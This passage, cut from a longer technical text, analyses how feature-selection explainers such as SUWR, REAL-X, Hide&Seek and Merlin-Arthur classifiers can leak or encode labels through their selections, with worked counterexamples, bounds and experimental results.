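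In the switch example, SUWR can reveal $c$ first for every input, then $a$ if $c = 1$ or $b$ if $c = 0$, and stop. It can't use $c = 1$ to decide to reveal only $a$, because it would have to look at $c$ and then hide it again, which the method forbids.

The proof that SUWR never leaks follows the process step by step. Let $q_t(S \mid x)$ be the probability that the process reaches step $t$ with exactly the features in $S$ revealed. Then

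$$q_{t+1}(S \mid x) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} q_t(R \mid x)\,\big[1 - \text{stop}_t(x_R)\big]\,\text{select}_t(S \setminus R \mid x_R).$$

At the start, $S$ is empty and $q_0$ doesn't depend on the input. Each later step multiplies by factors that depend only on $x_R$, and $R$ is part of $S$. So $q_t(S \mid x)$ and the probability of stopping there can depend only on $x_S$. Oosterhuis and colleagues showed that this condition is equivalent to the absence of both label leakage and feature leakage.

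The guarantee comes from how the method selects features, so it holds however the networks learn. Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector and predictor jointly, which produced the codes in L2X and INVASE. Joint training does no harm here because, although the predictor still approaches $F(y \mid x_S, s)$, this equals $F(y \mid x_S)$ for a leak-free selector, so there is no code to learn. During training, the method draws a full sequence of steps for each input, ignoring the stop decisions, and weights the loss at each step by the probability of stopping there.

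SUWR also prevents the one-sided selections that EVAL-X accepts. In the nine-clue example, a selector could reach the best log score while revealing only clues that support the predicted label. SUWR must reveal a clue before its selection can depend on which label that clue supports, so any opposing clue it reveals stays in the explanation.

### The price of a blind first choice

At the first step the selector has no information about the input, so it makes the same choice, or draws from the same distribution, for every input. With a limit of one feature, SUWR can do no better on the switch example than always revealing $a$ or always revealing $b$, which predicts the label correctly 70% of the time. As shown earlier, the same is true of every leak-free selector with that limit.

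Choosing the first feature without seeing any of the input does little harm when one feature is useful for every input. On the eleven-feature synthetic data, SUWR learned to reveal the control-flow feature first and selected it for 100% of inputs. It found at least 97% of the relevant features on all six datasets. On the three datasets with a control-flow feature, its AUROC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, within 0.01 of the AUROC of a predictor given exactly the relevant features. REAL-X's AUROC on the same three was 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842.

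Images are harder because the informative region can be in a different place in each one. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, centres every item, so a fixed first patch is a reasonable start. SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that revealed the same patches for every image was with ten. In photographs where the object can be anywhere, the first few patches would often show only background. Each step also needs another pass through the selector, so Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed the Fashion-MNIST images in patches of nine pixels at a time.

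The order of the steps can itself be informative. For one handwritten 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch ruled out 8 because it was blank where an 8 would have had a stroke. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8.

They also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector, provided that every combination of feature values is possible. They could not complete a proof, and the conjecture is false. A counterexample needs only three fair, independent bits:

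- If the first bit is 0 and the second is 1, reveal those two.
- If the second bit is 0 and the third is 1, reveal those two.
- If the third bit is 0 and the first is 1, reveal those two.
- If all three bits are equal, reveal all of them.

Exactly one rule applies to each input, and whether it applies depends only on the bits it reveals, so this selector is leak-free. But SUWR can't produce it, because SUWR has to reveal some bit first, and each of the three bits stays hidden for two of the eight inputs. The difference matters little in practice. For a label with five values, one for each of the three rules and one for each of the two all-equal inputs, this selector reveals 2.25 bits on average and SUWR needs 2.5.

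### Finding the leak-free limit

For small problems with a known distribution, Oosterhuis and colleagues can compute the best leak-free selector of any kind. A leak-free selector has one probability $\theta_{S,a}$ for each explanation, meaning each subset $S$ with values $a$, because the hidden values may not affect it. They choose these probabilities to minimize

$$\sum_{S,a} \theta_{S,a}\; P(x_S = a)\,\big[\text{loss}(S,a) + \lambda |S|\big],$$

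where $\text{loss}(S,a)$ is the expected loss of a predictor that knows $F(y \mid x_S = a)$ exactly. For each input, the probabilities of its possible explanations must add up to 1. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in $\theta$, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the optimum. Repeating this for different values of $\lambda$ gives the lowest loss that any leak-free selector can achieve with a given average number of features.

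A binary feature can be 0, 1 or hidden, so $d$ of them give $3^d$ probabilities to choose. That is 27 for the switch example and 59,049 for ten features, which limits the method to toy problems.

In the switch example, the best log score without leakage rises linearly from −0.693 with no features revealed to −0.325 with an average of two. With an average of one, the best score is −0.509, which a selector can reach by tossing a coin to decide whether to reveal nothing or both $c$ and the relevant bit. A selector that reveals only the bit that the label follows also uses one feature, but scores −0.441 under an exact EVAL-X model. No leak-free selector can score that high with an average of one feature, so the score alone is enough to prove that this selector leaks.

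The proof holds however the predictor was trained, because the linear program restricts only the selector and assumes the best possible predictor. No explainer with a leak-free selector can therefore exceed the limit.

Oosterhuis and colleagues ran this test with ten fair, independent bits in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1:

$$y = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} x_{2i-1}\,x_{2i}\Big)^2.$$

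Every method was trained and scored on all 1,024 inputs, so sampling error cannot explain the results. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat the leak-free limit. TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features and predicts within a single model, predicted perfectly with only two features. SUWR came close to the limit but never exceeded it.

The fewest features needed for perfect prediction can also be worked out by hand. A leak-free selector can reveal the first bit of each pair and add the second only if the first is 1. This takes an average of 1.5 features per pair, the minimum for any leak-free selector. A selector that sees all the features before choosing can reveal a single 0 wherever a pair contains one, and both bits only when both are 1, for an average of 1.25 per pair. If the predictor also reads the mask, the selector only needs to use the mask to encode which of the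 six possible labels is correct.

| What the selector sees | What the predictor uses | Fewest features, on average, for perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it has revealed | Revealed values | 7.5 |
| Everything | Revealed values | 6.25 |
| Everything | Revealed values and the mask | 0.6 |

A selector can beat the leak-free limit without encoding the label, as the middle row shows. If the selector finds a 0 in a pair and reveals it, that value alone proves that the pair adds nothing to the sum. The selection carries no further information about the label, though it carries some about the other bit. In the nine-clue example, too, revealing a number of supporting clues equal to the margin takes 3.9 clues on average, while a leak-free selector would need all nine for the same log score.

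TabNet's result proves encoding because two features are far fewer than the 6.25 needed to predict perfectly from feature values. The predictor must have gotten the rest of its information about the label from the mask. For a method only slightly beyond the limit, the test proves only feature leakage.

### Replacing hidden features with random draws

Hide&Seek, the explainer of Ellinson and colleagues, lets the selector read the whole input but replaces each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the training data, rather than with a placeholder. The predictor never receives the mask and has no placeholders from which to recover it.

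Training uses a softened version of this. The selector outputs a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives the blend

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the random draw. Gradients can pass through this formula, so both networks learn together under one objective, without the special estimators that INVASE and REAL-X need. The penalty on the average of the $m_j$ starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the predictor learn before the selector has to economize. After training, a feature counts as selected if its $m_j$ is above 0.5.

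In the switch example, suppose a selector reveals only the bit that the label follows. A predictor that reads the mask is right 90% of the time. Hide&Seek's predictor receives that bit and two random ones, with nothing to mark which is which. It is right 90% of the time when the values in the positions of $a$ and $b$ agree and half the time when they differ, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Revealing $c$ as well restores the 90%, which gives the selector an incentive to keep the control-flow feature.

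The published results are consistent with this. On the three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, the median run of Hide&Seek selected that feature for 100% of inputs, compared with 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Hide&Seek also found 97% to 99% of all relevant features, and at most 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It has about 3,000 parameters and took five seconds to train and produce explanations.

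Drawing each value separately ignores correlations between features, so a predictor could detect a replacement that doesn't fit the rest of the input. Ellinson and colleagues tested for this by correlating the eleven features with one another, in steps up to 0.9. Hide&Seek still selected the control-flow feature for at least 99.4% of inputs on average. INVASE's results varied widely, and at a correlation of 0.1 it selected the feature for only 6%. Hide&Seek was less precise on the strongly correlated credit card data. It found 87% to 96% of the relevant features in the control-flow tasks, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant.

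### A code that survives random replacement

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealized version of their method, where the mask is strictly 0 or 1 and the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the revealed ones. They reason that the predictor's input $Z$ then has the same distribution as a real input $X$, so the predictor can't distinguish real values from replacements and has no code to exploit.

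Their derivation writes the distribution of $Z$ as

$$p(Z) = p(x_S)\,p(\hat{x}_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

and matches it to $p(X)$ term by term. That is correct for a fixed subset $S$. But the selector chooses $S$ after reading $X$, and the values it lets through may not have the distribution $p(x_S)$. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the same appendix, for an alternative way of generating replacements called knockoffs, but they don't apply it to their own argument.

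A small example shows that the conclusion is false. Suppose the label is a fair bit that depends on some features of the input, and the input also contains two fair noise bits, independent of each other and of everything else. The selector computes the label and always reveals exactly one noise bit. It reveals the second if only the second equals the label, and the first otherwise. Because all the features are independent, fresh random draws are exactly the conditional replacements required by the argument.

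| Noise bits that equal the label | Probability | Bit revealed | Chance that the first value equals the label | Chance that the second value equals the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first, or both | 1/2 | First | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the second | 1/4 | Second | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/4 | First | 0 | 1/2 |

A predictor that reads the first value is right with probability $1/2 + 1/8 = 62.5\%$, and a jointly trained predictor will learn to do so. Without a code, it could only guess. An exact EVAL-X model scores the selection at −0.693, the same as an empty mask, because a noise bit predicts the label with only 50% accuracy.

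In this example $Z$ even has the same distribution as $X$. The two values that the predictor receives are fair and independent of each other, and nothing in them shows which is real. The predictor still does better than chance, because the selector reveals the real values that agree with the label. To rule out leakage, $Z$ would need the same relationship to the label as the revealed values have on their own, and matching the distribution of the inputs doesn't ensure that.

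The code becomes stronger if the selector may choose how many features to reveal. With one noise bit, revealing it only when it equals the label gives the predictor 75% accuracy. With nine noise bits treated the same way, each value matches the label 75% of the time, and a majority vote is right 95% of the time. That code reveals 4.5 bits on average. If the label is the parity of twelve other bits, an honest explanation has to reveal all twelve. The code then scores better than both the honest explanation and an empty one for any penalty between about 0.02 and 0.12 nats per feature.

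The published experiments probably wouldn't provoke a code that picks convenient values. In the synthetic data, at most five features determine the label, so an honest explanation is short. Hide&Seek's near-perfect selection of the control-flow feature shows that random replacement stops the code that INVASE and L2X learned, in which the gap left by an unselected feature signals the label. Testing for codes that pick convenient values would require data in which honest explanations are long, and an EVAL-X model to score the selections.

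The softened masks may allow a simpler way to encode the label. Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and the selector sets its $m_j$ to 0.01. Half the time the random draw differs from the real value, and the predictor then receives 0.01 or 0.99, which never occurs in real inputs. A selector could use these values to mark one class at almost no penalty, and the feature would not count as selected because its $m_j$ is far below 0.5. Rounding the masks before scoring a trained model would show whether its predictions depend on these values.

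### Training the predictor against a hostile selector

A third design discourages the predictor from relying on codes. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor, Arthur, with two selectors. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which selector chose the features, and Arthur can answer "don't know". The 2019 paper that described the comma and full-stop code for text had already used a hostile selector, but its theory assumed independent features and gave no numerical guarantee.

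Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the idea with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. Merlin could reveal the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana could then reveal the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid this error, Arthur has to decline to answer when he sees only sea or sky, so Merlin has to reveal something that occurs in only one class.

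The same pressure applies to control-flow features. In the switch example with a perfectly reliable label, Arthur can classify every input correctly if Merlin reveals only the bit that the label follows. But Morgana can reveal the other bit, which contradicts the label for half of the inputs, and Arthur cannot tell that it is the wrong one. If Merlin also reveals $c$, Arthur can refuse to answer unless he receives both $c$ and the bit it points to, and then Morgana never succeeds.

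The guarantee concerns what Wäldchen and colleagues call average precision. An input matches an explanation if it has the same values in the same positions, and the explanation's precision is the share of matching inputs that belong to the same class as the explained input. Average precision is the mean of this share over all explained inputs. It conditions on the revealed values and not on the selection, so it equals the average probability that an exact EVAL-X model would give to the correct class. At a precision of 1, the revealed values determine the class, so the selection adds no information about it.

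Computing precision directly is infeasible for most data, because a large enough piece of an image occurs only once. The theorem bounds it using error rates that anyone can measure on a test set. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's features, and $\varepsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana gets him to give the wrong one, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Then

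$$\text{precision} \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\alpha^{-1}B^{-1}\varepsilon_s}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two constants describe how Morgana could fail to expose a code:

- $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's. It is low if she seldom finds one of Merlin's convincing features in an input of the wrong class that contains one.
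- $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, is high if some set of features is packed into a few inputs of one class and spread over many inputs of the other.

Wäldchen and colleagues show why $\kappa$ matters with an invented set of 14 pictures for which $\kappa$ is 6. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture that shows six different fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture that shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them predicts the class and the precision is 50%. Yet if Merlin reveals a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, the code fails only on the two pictures with six objects, and both error rates are 1/7.

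If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally common, and $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are 1, the bound guarantees a precision of at least 90%. Raising $\kappa$ to 10 lowers that guarantee to about 60%. Nobody can yet measure $\kappa$ on realistic data. Its general upper limit is the number of possible features per input, which is exponential in the number of pixels if any subset of pixels can be a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are small, and conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover the features that exploit a large $\kappa$. The theorem also covers only two classes and requires each input to have one correct class, so it doesn't apply to noisy labels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, also states the guarantees for two classes.

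With few features, Morgana can search exhaustively instead of learning, as with census records, where 14 features give 3,432 subsets of seven. A separate theorem then needs neither $\alpha$ nor $\kappa$. If the best possible Arthur fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs against a perfect Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the data. They may not do so on the full data, as the fish and fruit example shows.

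Wäldchen and colleagues tested the design on census records by training a classifier to accept only men, while penalizing Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could reveal one feature. Without Morgana, Merlin learned to reveal education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature encoded sex. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana on at least 90% of inputs, Merlin went back to revealing sex directly. A much higher penalty stopped Merlin from revealing sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance. For this test they had removed marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. With those features present, Merlin can convey a person's sex through feature values that do carry the information.

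They also checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where precision can be estimated because small pieces of a digit recur in other images. The bound was always below the estimate, as expected if the assumptions hold. It was tight for larger selections but loose for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

Unlike EVAL-X, the method doesn't need Arthur to approximate $F(y \mid x_S)$ well. If Arthur is a poor classifier, the measured error rates rise and the bound weakens, but it remains valid. An auditor could therefore test someone else's explainer by training a new Morgana against it. The result would be informative only if that Morgana were about as capable as the Merlin under test, since a weak Morgana would make any code look safe. The design also doesn't address feature leakage, because Merlin reads the whole input.

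### Three verdicts on REAL-X

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as avoiding information leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks information, and Puli and colleagues conclude that it encodes the label. Ellinson and colleagues' assessment applies only to the predictor, which never learns to associate masks with labels.

Jethani and colleagues concluded from this that the predictor cannot make accurate predictions from selections that encode the label or omit control-flow features. The claim about encoding holds for position-based codes, apart from errors in the trained predictor. The claim about control-flow features is wrong, because in the switch example an exact predictor is still 90% accurate when it sees only the bit that the label follows.

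Oosterhuis and colleagues say REAL-X still leaks because its remedy, adding noise to the masks, doesn't go far enough, but that noise affects only the predictor's training. Their ten-bit test rewards the selector for using hidden values, since selecting a 0 from each pair takes 1.25 fewer features than the best leak-free selector needs, with no loss of accuracy. REAL-X exceeds the leak-free limit, which proves that it leaks features but doesn't show whether it encodes the label. On the synthetic data in the same paper, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for 100% of inputs.

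Puli and colleagues showed REAL-X encoding the label, but only when they limited it to one feature or one image patch. The switch example reproduces all three verdicts as the penalty crosses the thresholds worked out earlier.

| Penalty per feature (nats) | What REAL-X's objective favours | Can the predictor read the mask? | Does the selection encode the label? | Does it leak hidden values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
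| Below 0.116 | Two bits that predict as well as all three | No | No | Possibly |
| 0.116 to 0.252 | One bit that equals the likelier label | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.252 | Nothing | No | No | No |

The "possibly" in the first row is due to ties. When $a = b$, revealing those two bits predicts the label as well as revealing $c$ and the relevant bit. A selector might therefore reveal $a$ and $b$ whenever they are equal, and $c$ with the relevant bit otherwise. Whenever it reveals $c$, a reader who knows this rule can infer that the hidden bit differs from the relevant bit.

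How each paper scores REAL-X adds to the confusion. Oosterhuis and colleagues score every explainer with its own predictor. For L2X, a result beyond the limit may come from a code that only L2X's predictor can decode, which an EVAL-X model would reveal. REAL-X's predictor has the same training objective as EVAL-X, so an EVAL-X model would largely confirm its result. Ellinson and colleagues mainly count how many of the known relevant features each method selects. This detects a missing control-flow feature, but not a selector that keeps that feature and leaks other information.

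Hide&Seek would do no better than REAL-X by the stricter standard. In the ten-bit test, its selector could also reveal a single 0 from each pair that contains one. Randomly replacing the other bit would not matter, because a pair containing a 0 adds nothing to the sum. The predictor would always be right with an average of 6.25 features, and no leak-free selector can achieve that accuracy with so few.
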